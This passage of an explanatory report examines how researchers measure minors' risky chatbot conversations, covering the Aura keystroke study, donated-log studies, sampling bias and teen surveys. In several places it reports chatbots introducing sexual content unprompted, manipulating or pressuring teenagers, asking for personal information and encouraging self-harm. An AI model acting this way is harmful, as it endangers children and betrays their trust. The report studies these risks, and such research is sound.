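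Another dispute concerned the choice of measure. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who later worked as a consultant for Instagram, told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that in an internal survey from 2021, about one in eight users aged 13 to 15 reported an unwanted sexual advance on Instagram in the previous week. Meta's public reports instead gave the share of content views that were of posts breaking its rules. For bullying on Instagram in late 2021, that share was five or six in every 10,000. Meta replied that surveys and content counts measure different things and that it used both to improve its products. That is true, but parents reading the public reports saw only the content measure, with its very small percentages.

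In September 2025, current and former employees alleged that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. One of them, the researcher Jason Sattizahn, described an interview in Germany in which a teenage boy said that adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said his manager ordered the recording and notes deleted. Meta called the allegations a false narrative built from a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since 2022. It also said that privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Even if the law required Meta to delete the recording, the company could have kept an anonymous count of such reports.

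These cases come from social media and don't prove that chatbot companies hide similar findings. OpenAI voluntarily published its 2025 rates, which led to headlines about more than a million suicidal users. A company that published nothing would have avoided such headlines, so every company has a reason not to publish, even if its product is no worse than others. Rules requiring all large chatbot companies to publish the same figures would remove that disadvantage of publishing.

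Without such rules, a company could still make its figures more credible by committing in advance to what it will report. Medical researchers do this when they register a clinical trial and name the outcome they will measure before they know the results. A chatbot company could announce that it will publish its teenage suicide-risk rate every quarter, state the definition and the classifier's error rates, and have outside clinicians label a random sample. People would then notice if a quarter's figure was missing and could ask why.

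## What have outside researchers found in real conversations?

Outside researchers have studied minors' real chatbot conversations mainly by recording what children type on their phones or by asking young people for copies of their chats. Recording has reached far more children. The biggest academic study so far is probably by Maheux and colleagues, who analysed what 3,363 young Americans typed into 88 chatbot apps between January and September 2025.

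### What the Aura keyboard recorded

Maheux and colleagues used data from the optional keyboard in Aura's parental monitoring app, which stored what children typed but not the chatbots' replies. They included only apps whose main purpose is chatting with AI, such as ChatGPT and Character.AI. They excluded the chatbots inside Snapchat and Facebook, spoken conversations, and anything typed into a web browser.

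The researchers collected 42,355 "user-app-days", each containing everything one person typed into one app on one day. If a girl asks ChatGPT about chemistry and later mentions a lonely lunch, that is one user-app-day. If she also uses Character.AI that day, that is another. The researchers chose whole days because sessions vary so much in length, and a shorter window could split a long conversation.

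A few heavy users supplied a large share of the data. Over the 273 days, the median user appeared on four days, the average was 12.6, and the most frequent user appeared on 247. Half of the user-app-days contained six messages or fewer, but the largest contained 2,865.

Some of the ages parents entered are clearly wrong, since eight users are listed as one year old. No age was available for another 227 users.

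### Sorting the messages into themes

Maheux and colleagues drew up 11 themes, partly from an earlier Common Sense Media survey and partly from reading the messages. They added violence because it kept turning up. A theme applied to a user-app-day if it appeared even once, and most themes could overlap. The girl's evening would count as using AI as a tool, and probably also as either friend-like conversation or seeking support for sadness.

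Two people each labelled 200 records, 40 of which they had in common. They agreed on 80% of the shared records and on 96.1% of the yes-or-no decisions about each theme. The second figure overstates their agreement because most themes are absent from most days, and absence is often easy to agree on, as with romance in a maths question. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement.

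The researchers settled the disagreements and used the resulting 360 records to test an OpenAI model, which then labelled the whole collection. The model's macro-F1 score was 0.807. An F1 score combines a classifier's precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

"Macro" means the researchers calculated a score for each theme and took the plain average, so a rare theme counts as much as a common one.

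A score of about 0.8 is respectable, but a model with that score may still count too many cases or too few. Suppose 100 days truly contain a theme. A model that flags 100 days and gets 80 right scores 0.80, and its total is correct. A model that flags 140 days, 96 of them correctly, also scores 0.80 but overcounts by 40%. A model that flags only 67 days, all correctly, scores 0.80 too but misses a third of the cases.

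The average can also hide weak performance on rare themes. If the 360 test records resembled the full collection, only about 11 would contain a request for support with sadness or anxiety, so two or three mistakes would noticeably change the score for that theme.

### What the young people wrote about

The table gives the main results. The last column, calculated from the study's counts, shows the average number of user-app-days with each theme among users who had at least one.

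| Theme | Share of users | Share of user-app-days | Average per user with the theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI as a tool | 83% | 62% | 9.4 |
| Friend-like conversation | 25% | 6% | 3.1 |
| Violence | 21% | 15% | 9.2 |
| General role-play | 18% | 9% | 6.0 |
| Sexual role-play | 16% | 15% | 11.8 |
| Requests for sexual material or information | 16% | 3% | 2.6 |
| Practising social situations | 15% | 3% | 2.4 |
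| Romantic role-play | 15% | 8% | 7.1 |
| Support for sadness or anxiety | 12% | 3% | 3.1 |
| Support for anger or frustration | 8% | 1% | 2.3 |

The remaining theme covers days when a user typed only a greeting or something with equally little content. A third of users had at least one such day.

Using chatbots as tools accounted for 80% of user-app-days at ages 16 and 17, but about half among children under 12. Violence appeared on 15% to 24% of the under-12s' user-app-days, compared with 6% to 8% at ages 16 and 17. Sexual role-play appeared on 11% to 19% for the under-12s and at most 8% for the older group.

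The figures for the youngest children are striking but come from small groups. There were only 122 ten-year-olds, with 1,196 user-app-days in total, so a few who role-played often could change the percentage a lot. Children under 12 also account for only a tenth of all user-app-days. Even at the top rate of 19%, they would have accounted for about 830 of the 6,393 days with sexual role-play. Most of the rest must have come from those aged 12 to 15.

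Role-play and violence were common on companion apps such as Character.AI, PolyBuzz and CHAI. But ChatGPT has so many users that it appeared under every theme. More than 250 of the 417 people who sought support for sadness or anxiety used ChatGPT, as did more than 450 of the 852 who talked to a chatbot as a friend. A study of companion apps alone would have missed many of these conversations.

User-app-days with violence contained the most typed words, followed by those with sexual and then romantic role-play. Maheux and colleagues interpret this as a sign of greater engagement, which it may be, but the coding rule also explains part of the pattern. A day with 2,000 words offers many more chances for one violent sentence than a day with ten, so days with more words will tend to include the rarer themes even if those themes don't make users more engaged.

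Violence and sexual role-play often occurred on the same day. The daily totals can't show whether they occurred in the same scene, but the researchers noticed many explicit examples of violent sexual role-play while reading.

Six of the paper's nine authors were Aura employees, and two of those six held shares in the company. Two of the three university authors had done paid consulting or been retained as an expert witness in lawsuits over social media. The paper discloses these interests. They don't make the counts wrong, but they make it more important for somebody else to check the coding, which is difficult because the raw messages aren't public.

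### Users, days and conversations

Requests for support with sadness or anxiety appear on 3% of user-app-days but among 12% of users. Both figures are correct, and a simple formula connects them:

share of days = share of users × (their average number of days with the theme ÷ the average number of days for all users)

For sadness and anxiety, 12.4% × 3.1 ÷ 12.6 gives about 3%. For sexual role-play, 16.2% × 11.8 ÷ 12.6 gives about 15%. Similar numbers of users did each, but those who role-played sexually did so on nearly 12 days each, while those who sought support did so on about three. A newspaper that ranked the themes by days would report sexual role-play as five times as common as seeking support, although only about 1.3 times as many users did it.

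A school counsellor who wants to know how many pupils might confide in a chatbot needs the share of users. The share of days is more useful to a company deciding how often its safeguards have to work.

The share of users counted also depends on how long researchers watch. Suppose every child has a 1% chance of mentioning sadness on any day she uses a chatbot. A child who uses one on four days has about a 4% chance of being counted, compared with 63% for a child who uses one on 100 days. The 12% in the Aura study covers up to nine months of use, so readers can't compare it with a company's weekly rate without adjustment.

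Researchers must also choose whether to include children who don't use chatbots. Everyone in the keystroke study had used at least one chatbot app. In a related analysis of children monitored by Aura, about half of those aged 15 to 17 and 20.5% of those aged 10 to 12 had used a chatbot on their phones, according to Scimex's *Around half of US teens are using AI chatbots*. If 12% of the chatbot users aged 15 to 17 sought support for sadness or anxiety, that would be about 6% of all monitored children that age.

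School monitoring companies usually count conversations instead. Securly, which sells web filtering and safety software to schools, examined nearly 1.2 million exchanges between students and AI on school technology in more than 1,300 American districts, from December 2025 to February 2026. Education Week (2026) reports that about one in five exchanges involved problems such as cheating, bullying or self-harm, and that about one in 50 were flagged for violence, cyberbullying or self-harm.

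One in 50 of 1.2 million interactions is about 24,000. These could have come from 24,000 students or from 2,000 students who each set off a dozen alerts, and a school would respond very differently in the two cases. The one-in-five figure is even harder to use because it counts copied essays and threats of self-harm together. Securly's update, *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days* (2026), covers nearly twice as many conversations, but more data of the same kind can't show what share of students had the conversations being counted.

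Comparisons between studies can mislead when the units differ. Maheux and colleagues compare their 15% figure for violence with earlier research in which fewer than 10% of young people's text-message conversations were antisocial or sexual, and suggest that the design of companion chatbots may explain the difference. But their unit, the user-app-day, can contain several conversations, and one violent sentence in any of them is enough for the whole day to count as violent, so some of the gap would exist even if young people wrote to chatbots exactly as they text their friends.

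### Why violent or sexual role-play is not yet harm

The violence theme covers a wide range of writing. One of the study's made-up examples, "He came at me with rage and I blocked his punch", could come from a superhero story. A fictional sword fight and a description of hurting a classmate would each add a day to the same total. The theme for requests for sexual material or information is just as mixed, and includes both asking for a naked picture and asking what a condom is.

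These counts are an imperfect measure of exposure. If a 13-year-old asks for a naked picture and the chatbot refuses, the keyboard records the request even though the child has seen nothing. The counts can also miss exposure. If a chatbot introduced sex into an innocent adventure and the child changed the subject, her typing might contain no trace of it. Maheux and colleagues suggest that some of the violent messages may be reactions to chatbots that started or escalated a scene, but they couldn't test this without the chatbots' replies.

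The study also didn't measure outcomes in the children's lives, so it can't identify harm. The paper notes that some sexual curiosity is normal for teenagers, and that the evidence on violent media is mixed, partly because young people who seek it out often have other problems.

An 11-year-old's sexual role-play with a commercial chatbot is a good reason to examine the app, even if no one can show that the child was harmed. A regulator could reasonably require companies to prevent such role-play with children because of the exposure alone. But the 16% of users who took part in sexual role-play can't be reported as the share who were harmed.

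### How a donated conversation reaches a researcher

Data donation lets researchers see the chatbot's side of the conversation. Users request a copy of their chat history from the service, download it and decide what to share. Researchers then remove identifying details, divide the text into pieces and label each one.

Yu and colleagues followed these steps for *YouthSafe*, with 344 conversations from 11 teenagers and four young adults. The chats came from ChatGPT, Character.AI, Poe and the chatbots in Snapchat and Meta's apps, so they included two products that the Aura study left out.

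Yu and colleagues wanted to build a tool that could react during a conversation, so they cut the logs into 3,999 snippets, each containing one message and its reply. They began with a list of 84 risks from earlier research and added seven they found in the logs, including chatbots that introduced sexual undertones without being asked. Three researchers independently labelled the first 15% of the snippets, reached an agreement score of 0.84, and then divided up the rest.

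They marked 918 snippets, or 23%, as unsafe. The largest groups, which overlap, were:

- sexual and intimate boundary violations (398 snippets);
- undue influence and manipulation (328);
- self-harm, grooming and mental health risks (283).

The 23% is a share of exchanges from 15 people who chose what to hand over. It could reflect a few risky exchanges from each participant or hundreds from two who were in a long romance with a chatbot. The team also used AI models to generate 8,450 snippets covering rare risks, which brought the unsafe share of the combined collection to 61%. That figure results from how the researchers built the collection, so it doesn't indicate how often young people encounter such risks.

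The labelled snippets made it possible to test existing safety filters. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged under 5% of the exchanges that the researchers considered risky, although about 91% of its flags were correct. The team's own classifier found 89% of the risky exchanges. The comparison favours the new classifier because it was trained on the same collection of donated and generated chats that the test snippets came from, while OpenAI's tool uses its own, narrower definitions of danger. Nearly three-quarters of the test snippets were written by AI. Even so, a filter that flags so few risky exchanges would be a poor way to estimate how often minors encounter these risks.

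*Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* drew on 253 Character.AI logs donated by 11 people aged 13 to 21. Yaman Yu led both studies, so some of the donors may be the same. For this paper, the researchers used the logs as interview material and calculated no rates. They picked eight extracts that differed in topic and character, then cut these to four per interview because pilot sessions with all eight had taken more than four hours.

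In the interviews, parents and experts in child development sometimes disagreed about how serious the same extract was. Parents tended to rate a conversation as high risk as soon as suicide or flirting came up. The experts looked for repetition, such as frequent references to self-harm or months of dependence on one character. A researcher who labels single exchanges is working more like the parents, and may flag an isolated dark joke but miss a slow change across many exchanges.

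### Larger donations

Data donation can work with hundreds of minors. *Digital Data Donation With Adolescents* describes a study of more than 300 adolescents that collected 275 files, with donation rates of 65.8% for TikTok and 78.9% for Instagram. Many participants, especially the younger ones, at first found the idea confusing and worried about sharing sensitive information. Sharing a chatbot history might worry them more, since it can contain things they have told nobody else.

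The large donations of chatbot data have come from broader or adult samples. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users used their GDPR data rights to donate 825,000 interactions with ChatGPT, an average of 2,750 each, which is enough to follow how a person's use changes. A similar study of teenagers would be the obvious next step, but it would contain far more private material than the 344 conversations in *YouthSafe*.

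Exports from companion apps can be much less informative. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) collected Character.AI and Replika histories from adults aged 18 to 76. Only 63 participants had files with usable timestamps. Their histories covered an average of 92 days, but the median was 0.1 days, or less than two and a half hours, so about half were too short to show how a relationship developed.

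Researchers also have to decide what counts as a real conversation. That study removed 41 transcripts of story-based role-play and kept 114. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated companion transcripts and kept 145 after dropping very short ones and role-play unconnected with the user's real identity. Such rules make sense in a study of emotional dependence, but applied to the Aura data, they could remove much of the sexual and violent role-play that made the results alarming. Two teams could therefore describe the same teenager's account very differently.

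The transcripts in *When Chatbots Accommodate* also lack the settings behind each character. If a character is possessive, readers may not be able to tell from the text whether the company designed it that way or the user asked for a jealous boyfriend. That can make it harder to work out what the company should change.

### Screen recordings and interviews

Researchers for Ofcom's *Children's Media Lives* (2026) interviewed 17 young people at home for two to four hours each between November 2025 and January 2026. Fifteen then kept a diary for two weeks and had a second interview. Those with smartphones also recorded short clips of themselves scrolling through their favourite platforms.

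The clips show little chatbot use, and most of the report's material on chatbots comes from the interviews. One older participant had noticed blood in their urine and asked ChatGPT about it because they were too embarrassed to ask a person. By the participant's account, ChatGPT mentioned kidney stones and advised seeing a doctor if the problem lasted another day or two. A log would have recorded the exact advice but might not have shown that the participant was embarrassed, which is more useful for a school nurse to know.

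In other cases, memory is a weak substitute for a log. Willow, 13, thought she had asked ChatGPT the year before for help either starting or ending a relationship, but said "I don't remember what the scenario was". But interviews can also reveal conversations that a participant's own export would miss. Suzy, who didn't have ChatGPT herself, used friends' phones to write stories about her classmates. If Suzy donated her own data, those stories wouldn't be in it, and a friend who donated hers would appear to have written them alone.

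Ofcom has also tried more frequent recording. In its *Children's Online Insight Panel*, 18 children kept diaries for three days a month over a year, on a platform that accepts videos, photographs and screen recordings. Researchers held follow-up interviews each quarter. This schedule makes it easier to ask about a conversation while the child still remembers it, but the child decides what to record.

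Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) used software on the phones, tablets and computers of British children aged 8 to 14 to record their use of apps and websites for 28 days. It covered the browsers and computers that the Aura study missed. The data can show that a child spent an hour on ChatGPT, but not whether she was discussing fractions or a fight with her mother.

### What each method can see

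| Method | The chatbot's replies | Chats the user later deleted | Change over months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring keyboard | No | Yes, if the child typed them on that keyboard | Yes, for frequent users |
| Donated export | Yes | Usually not | Yes, if the file has dates and the user shares enough of it |
| Screen recording | Only those the child films | Only if the child filmed them first | Only if the researchers keep coming back |
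| Interview | As the child remembers them | If the child mentions them | As the child remembers it |

Unlike an export, the keyboard can capture chats that are later deleted. If a boy describes self-harm to a chatbot and erases the conversation ten minutes later, the keyboard has already stored his words, but an export he makes next month will probably lack them. He can still keep a conversation from the researchers by switching keyboards first, and Maheux and colleagues expect that they missed some of the most explicit conversations this way.

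A gap in the keyboard data is also ambiguous. If a girl types to a companion app every night in March and the record then stops, she may have lost interest, or she may have turned the keyboard off and kept using the app. A complete export would show which happened, and it would also include the app's messages to her from March.

Published studies of minors have made least use of their data for studying change over months. The Aura keyboard collected data from some children for most of a year, but the paper adds their days together instead of tracing how each child's use changed. Yu and colleagues had conversations averaging nearly 12 turns and cut them into single exchanges. These choices reflected their aims, since the Aura team wanted to describe common uses and Yu's team wanted to detect risks as they arose. But to learn, for example, whether a child went from asking for homework help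 to confiding in a chatbot, researchers need the messages in order, with dates.

Another Aura project, described in the protocol *Technology Effects and Child Health*, may come closer. It would collect data from children's devices, including messages they send, alongside daily measures of their well-being. The researchers plan to compare each child with her own earlier record, so they can relate a bad week to her phone use that week and the week before. If the project records only outgoing messages, as the keystroke study did, it would still miss what other people or chatbots wrote to her.

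## Who is missing from the samples, and can the figures be corrected?

Most minors who use chatbots will never appear in a study of real conversations. Their absence matters because each step into a study is easier for some children than for others, so those who do appear are not typical. The invented 14-year-old who told a chatbot about her lonely lunch would have to complete seven steps. She needs a suitable device, a chatbot that the study records, an invitation, a parent's permission and her own willingness to take part. She must then still have the conversation, and share it uncut.

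### Devices, apps and invitations

The Aura keyboard study covered children with their own phone or tablet whose parents paid for monitoring, which cost $99 to $199 a year or up to $15.99 a month. Nearly all users (98.6%) had Apple devices. A child who has an Android phone, or who uses only a laptop shared with siblings, is almost certain to be missing from the sample.

Some studies also require heavy use. *Bowling with ChatGPT* accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. That rule suits a study of how use changes over time, but it excludes anyone who had one frightening exchange and never went back.

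Researchers often recruit teenagers through schools, and most schools may decline. *Exploring Patterns and Associated Factors of Physical Inactivity in Adolescents* invited 440 secondary schools in Hong Kong, and 20 agreed. In those 20 schools, 85% of the invited pupils completed the questionnaire, but that rate excludes pupils at the other 420 schools. Other teams recruit through parents. *I am here for you* (2025), a study of how adolescents respond to friendly chatbots, recruited parents from an online research panel and asked them to pass a survey link to their children, so teenagers whose parents had never joined such a panel could not take part.

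### What a parent's signature does to a sample

Far fewer children take part when a parent has to say yes (active consent) than when a child can take part unless a parent objects (passive consent). *Parent–Adolescent Communication, Siblings and Adolescent Coping Strategies* used passive consent, and 2% of parents refused while 94% of the students agreed to take part. *Adolescents’ reactions to participating in ethically sensitive research* describes an Australian study that needed active consent and sent forms home with 14,841 pupils. Only 21% of parents consented, about 7% refused, and 72% never replied, so the study probably lost far more pupils to forgotten forms than to objections.

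The missing pupils may differ from the rest. For their meta-analysis, *The Effects of Requiring Parental Consent for Research on Adolescents' Risk Behaviors*, Liu, Cox and colleagues combined 15 studies covering 104,074 children. Compared with studies that used passive consent, those that used active consent had lower response rates, more girls, younger participants and fewer African Americans, and found lower rates of substance use. Cha and colleagues cite the meta-analysis to support the view that the young people at highest risk are the least likely to be represented.

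That is plausible, but the meta-analysis compared different studies, whose pupils may have differed for other reasons. *The Change From Passive to Active Parental Consent on Sample Composition* (Koning and van der Rijst, 2026) has a better comparison, because a Dutch school switched from passive to active consent partway through a project on alcohol. The researchers already had answers from 691 pupils who could have continued, and only 50.9% did.

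The missing pupils drank more than those who stayed, as the meta-analysis would suggest. They were also older, more often girls and more often in higher education tracks. In the regression analysis, drinking did not predict which pupils were missing, and Koning and van der Rijst concluded that the missing pupils were not particularly an at-risk group. Some parents may have been shielding daughters from questions about alcohol. Pupils aged 16 or over could also decide for themselves whether to take part, and the researchers couldn't distinguish these pupils' refusals from their parents' failure to respond.

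Permission forms may not always remove the children in most trouble from a sample. A father who fears what his daughter has written to a chatbot might refuse to sign, but he might also sign because of that fear.

### From permission to a complete file

Published donation rates can leave out people who dropped out earlier in the study. *Digital Data Donation With Adolescents* reports a 78.9% donation rate for Instagram, which is 150 of the 190 participants who completed the final questionnaire. Those 150 donors were 42% of the 358 students who consented and 27% of the 558 who signed up. Only 58 of the students who consented were under 16. The researchers think younger pupils signed up least because a parent had to read and answer an email.

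A Dutch project lost participants in a similar way. *Promises & Pitfalls of Instagram Data Donations* (van Driel, 2022) describes 388 adolescents, of whom 287 had parental consent. Of these, 209 used Instagram, 148 agreed to donate their data and 104 did so. Some who didn't donate had forgotten their passwords, run out of space on their phones or couldn't find the file they had downloaded. Donors were about as old as the original group, but their schooling differed. The share on the pre-university track rose from 26% to 34%, and the share preparing for vocational education rose from 29% to 43%, so pupils in the remaining tracks dropped out most.

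*How Much Data Should I Request?* (2026) found that more participants dropped out when asked for longer periods of Facebook and Instagram data, largely because the platforms took longer to deliver the files. A researcher who asks for a year of chatbot conversations may likewise lose teenagers who would have shared a month.

The girl may also have deleted the conversation about lunch before anyone asked for it, or she may cut it from the file before donating. Wedel and Ohme (2026), in *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, asked 2,318 German adults for their data. Of the 297 who donated, 40 (13.5%) removed something first, often most or all of a category, such as their list of friends. They cut comments, searches and usernames, but never the list of TikTok videos they had watched, which appeared only as links. They were also younger than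 the other donors. Almost everything in a chatbot log is readable text, much of it written by the user, so teenagers may well cut more.

A study with the Australian permission rate of 21% and the Dutch project's donation rate of 50% among Instagram users with permission would get data from about a tenth of the teenagers it approached. This is only a rough guide, because the two rates come from different kinds of research.

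### When missing people change the answer

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 young users, and 500 of them (5%) have had a harmful conversation, such as one in which it encouraged self-harm. If only 5% of those 500 donate their chat logs because they are embarrassed, while 20% of the other users donate theirs, the researchers receive logs from 25 affected users and 1,900 others. The rate in their sample is 1.3%, compared with the true rate of 5%.

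Suppose instead that the researchers recruit through a monitoring app, and worried parents are the most eager to install it. If parents enrol 20% of the 500 and 5% of the rest, the same population appears to have a rate of 17.4%.

| Participation of affected users | Participation of other users | Affected users in the sample | Other users in the sample | Rate in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
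| 5% | 20% | 25 | 1,900 | 1.3% |
| 20% | 5% | 100 | 475 | 17.4% |
| 12% | 12% | 60 | 1,140 | 5.0% |
| 80% | 95% | 400 | 9,025 | 4.2% |

In the third row, 88% of users are missing and the answer is still right, because having had a harmful conversation made no difference to taking part. Bias arises when participation and the outcome move together. The fourth row has the same gap of 15 percentage points as the first but does much less damage, because the affected users are only slightly less likely to take part than the others. What counts is the ratio of the two participation rates:

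odds in the sample = true odds × (participation of affected users ÷ participation of other users)

The true odds are 500 to 9,500, or 1 to 19. In the first example the ratio is 1/4, which gives odds of 1 to 76, or 1 user in 77. In the second the ratio is 4, which gives odds of 4 to 19, or 4 users in 23.

A bigger sample doesn't help if the ratio stays the same. With ten times as many users and ten times as many donors, the first study's figure would still be 1.3%. The Center for Humane Technology, which wants a much larger system for donating chats, accepts that its data might represent only the kind of people who donate. The usual margin of error doesn't reflect this problem either, because it covers only chance variation in sampling. For 25 cases among 1,925 donors, the range is about 0.8% to 1.8%, well below the true 5%.

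Selection can also create a false trend. If a news story about chatbots raised the donation rate among affected teenagers from 5% to 10%, the measured rate would double to 2.6% even though the true rate had not changed.

### Weighting

The most common correction is weighting, which counts people from underrepresented groups more heavily. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 users are aged 13 to 15 and 6,000 are 16 or 17, and that 320 of the younger users and 180 of the older ones have had a harmful conversation. The younger users donate at 5% because they need a parent's permission, and the older ones at 20%. Within each age group, users who have had a harmful conversation are as likely to donate as those who haven't. The sample then contains 200 younger donors, 16 of them affected, and 1,200 older donors, 36 of them affected. Before weighting, the rate of affected donors is 52 out of 1,400, or 3.7%.

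Each younger donor stands for 20 users and each older donor for five. Multiplying the number of affected donors in each group by its weight gives 320 younger and 180 older affected users, who together make up 5% of all users. Weighting has removed the whole error because age was the only reason affected users were underrepresented.

Weighting by age fails when affected teenagers are less likely to donate than others of the same age. If they donate at 5% and everyone else at 20%, whatever their age, weighting by age moves the estimate only from 1.30% to 1.31%. Two 14-year-olds with the same school, phone and family income can still differ in whether they are affected, and researchers can't weight by that because they learn it only about the people who take part.

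Weighting also requires information about the sample and the population it should represent. Maheux and colleagues had no demographic information on the Aura users except age, so they couldn't have adjusted for sex, ethnicity or income. Very small groups are also hard to weight reliably. Only 41 of the Aura users had Android devices. If half of all young chatbot users had one, each of those 41 would have to count for as much as 81 Apple users, and a single unusual teenager could skew the result.

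### Comparison with a random sample

Researchers can learn more about the missing teenagers by picking a random sample from a list that covers nearly all teenagers, such as a school register, and asking each one a few questions about chatbots before requesting any logs. They would then know how the answers of those who donated logs differed from the answers of those who didn't.

Some studies have already used part of this design. In *Data Donation as a Method to Measure Physical Activity in Older Adults*, 2,086 people answered a survey, 606 were willing to donate data from their phones and 256 did. The researchers therefore had survey answers from the 1,830 who gave no data. *Differential Attrition Rates and Active Parental Consent* compared pupils with and without a parent's active consent, using answers that all of them had given earlier under passive consent.

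Suppose 6% of a random sample say that a chatbot has encouraged them to hurt themselves, but only 2% of those who later donate their conversations had said so. Donors with this experience are underrepresented by a factor of three, so researchers can count each of them three times. This is still weighting, but it uses something much more closely related to the outcome than age. Even a modest random sample is useful for this. With 600 teenagers and a true rate of 5%, the estimate would usually fall between roughly 3% and 7%, a wide range but one centred on the true rate.

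Weighting the donated conversations to match a random sample fails if that sample has the same gaps. Teenagers selected for it can refuse, and most will also need a parent's permission. A teenager who would hide a conversation from a donation study may also hide it from a questionnaire, and one who enjoyed a manipulative conversation may not report it as a bad one. If none of the worst-affected teenagers donate, weighting can't correct for their absence because there are no conversations from them to count more heavily.

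A chatbot company could make a stronger comparison because it holds logs for both donors and non-donors. It could run the same classifier on both groups and publish the two rates, although researchers would have to trust the company's figures.

### Worst-case bounds

Even when researchers know nothing about the missing users, they can calculate the lowest and highest rates that their data allow. In the first example, 25 of the 1,925 donors had a harmful conversation, and 8,075 users gave no data. If none of those 8,075 had one, the true rate is 25 out of 10,000, or 0.25%. If all of them did, it is 8,100 out of 10,000, or 81%.

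In the second example, the range is 1% to 95%. Both ranges include the true figure of 5%, which the estimates of 1.3% and 17.4% miss, but a regulator could hardly base a decision on either range.

Researchers can narrow the bounds by making assumptions. They might assume that the rate among non-donors is between half and five times the rate among donors. The range in the first example then shrinks to between 0.8% and 5.5%. If they assume a maximum of four times instead, the top of the range falls to 4.4%, which is below the true rate. Because the range depends mostly on the assumption, researchers should publish the results under several.

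Even the widest bounds can be wrong if donors remove parts of their logs. Suppose 13.5% of the 1,900 apparently unaffected donors removed something, as in Wedel and Ohme's study. If all of those who did removed a harmful conversation, the upper limit would rise from 81% to nearly 84%. The bounds also depend on accurate labelling and on the total number of users, which often only the company knows.

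### Does the Aura sample understate the risk?

Maheux and colleagues suggest that their study may underestimate how common and how severe risky chatbot conversations are among children in general. Parents who pay for a monitoring app probably supervise their children more than most, and a child who wants an explicit conversation can turn off the recording keyboard first. Liu, Chen and Brown (2020) lend some support to the argument about supervision, citing a substantial body of research that links parents' knowledge of their children's lives with less antisocial behaviour. But parents who buy an app don't necessarily have that knowledge. It sometimes comes from children who are happy to talk to their parents, and some parents may buy the software because their children won't talk to them.

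Parents may also start monitoring after something has gone wrong. A mother who finds sexual messages on her son's tablet has a stronger reason to pay $99 than one who has found nothing. If many customers are like her, the sample resembles the second worked example and the figures are too high. Maheux and colleagues acknowledge that younger children who are prone to taking risks may be monitored more, while older ones may be better at evading monitoring, for instance by using friends' devices. They raise this as a problem for comparing age groups, and it could exaggerate the difference they found between younger and older children. If risk-prone younger children are monitored more, that also weakens their argument that the overall figures are too low.

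Shared devices may also inflate the figures. If an older brother uses a nine-year-old's tablet for sexual role-play, the study counts it as hers. The missing browser data may matter more. If a teenager does homework with ChatGPT on a laptop and role-plays on her phone, the study records only the role-play. It leaves out teenagers who use chatbots only on a school laptop. Both patterns would make role-play look more common than it is.

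The study found sexual role-play among 16% of users. If children who did this were twice as likely as others to end up in the sample, the true share, calculated from the odds, would be about 9%. If they were half as likely, it would be about 28%. The published data do not show which estimate is closer to the truth, or whether the imbalance is larger than twofold.

The figures may be too low at some ages and too high at others. They seem more likely to be too low for 16- and 17-year-olds, who are probably the best at avoiding the keyboard. For children under 12, they are at least as likely to be too high, because of worried parents, shared tablets and wrongly entered birth dates. Aura could test part of this by asking parents, when they register, whether a particular incident prompted them to buy the app. If sexual role-play were much rarer among children whose parents answered no, worried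 parents would probably be pushing the figures up.

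## What can be learned without reading private conversations?

Researchers can study minors' use of chatbots without seeing anyone's private messages. They can survey teenagers about their experiences, test a chatbot with a simulated user (an adult or an AI model posing as a minor), or read teenagers' public posts about chatbots. These methods can also cover teenagers who would never hand over their chats.

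### Surveys of bad experiences

Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, who run a research centre on cyberbullying, surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 about 13 kinds of bad experience with chatbots. The Florida Atlantic University press release gives the share who reported at least one as 47.1%. *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) makes clear that this is a share of chatbot users, not of all teenagers.

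Among users, 32.3% said a chatbot had asked for personal information in a way that made them uncomfortable, 23.1% had felt manipulated or pressured, and 17% said a chatbot had shared false information about them. Depending on the behaviour, 13% to 19% said a chatbot had encouraged illegal, unethical or risky acts, self-harm, or suicidal thoughts.

Most of the experiences that Hinduja and Patchin call harms are exposure to possible harm, because the teenager's life may have gone on as before. They also vary enormously in severity, so the separate rates are more useful than the total. The 47.1% would include both a girl who felt uneasy when a chatbot asked which town she lives in so that it could look up a bus, and a boy whom a chatbot encouraged to hurt himself.

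The same teenagers must also often have reported several experiences. If the first three had occurred independently of one another, 57% of users would have had at least one of them, but only 47.1% reported any of the 13. Some teenagers may use worse chatbots than others, or seek out riskier conversations. Others may have ticked "yes" to everything as a joke or to finish quickly, which would distort the figures for rare experiences most. If a chatbot had really encouraged self-harm in 1% of users, and another 3% falsely ticked "yes" to everything, the survey would report 4%.

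Thirteen-year-olds reported several harms more often than older teenagers, and boys reported many harms more often than girls. Heterosexual teenagers also reported many harms more often than LGBTQ+ teenagers, which surprised the researchers because earlier studies had found more online risk among LGBTQ+ youth. Joke answers could explain part of this pattern, but so could real differences in use. Boys, for example, were more likely than girls to use chatbots for friendship, emotional support and romance.

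*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports an earlier Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 teenagers, conducted in April and May 2025. Of the 758 who had used AI companions, 34% had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did (19% once or twice, 9% occasionally and 6% frequently).

The rise from 34% to 47.1% isn't evidence that chatbots got worse, because one broad question about discomfort will bring fewer incidents to mind than a list of 13. Hinduja and Patchin's item about personal information produced 32.3% by itself. The surveys' figures for ordinary use also differ. Hinduja and Patchin found that 49.2% of users, or about 30% of all teenagers, had turned to chatbots for emotional or mental health support, while Robb and Mann found that 12% of all teenagers had. Both samples were nationally representative and large enough that chance could explain only a few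 percentage points, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in the wording, the definition of a chatbot, or the date.

Discomfort is also a poor guide to danger. A boy may feel very uncomfortable when a chatbot urges him to tell his mother about his self-harm, but enjoy talking to one that agrees nobody understands him. Robb and Mann warn that teenagers may not recognise inappropriate content, or may come to see it as normal.

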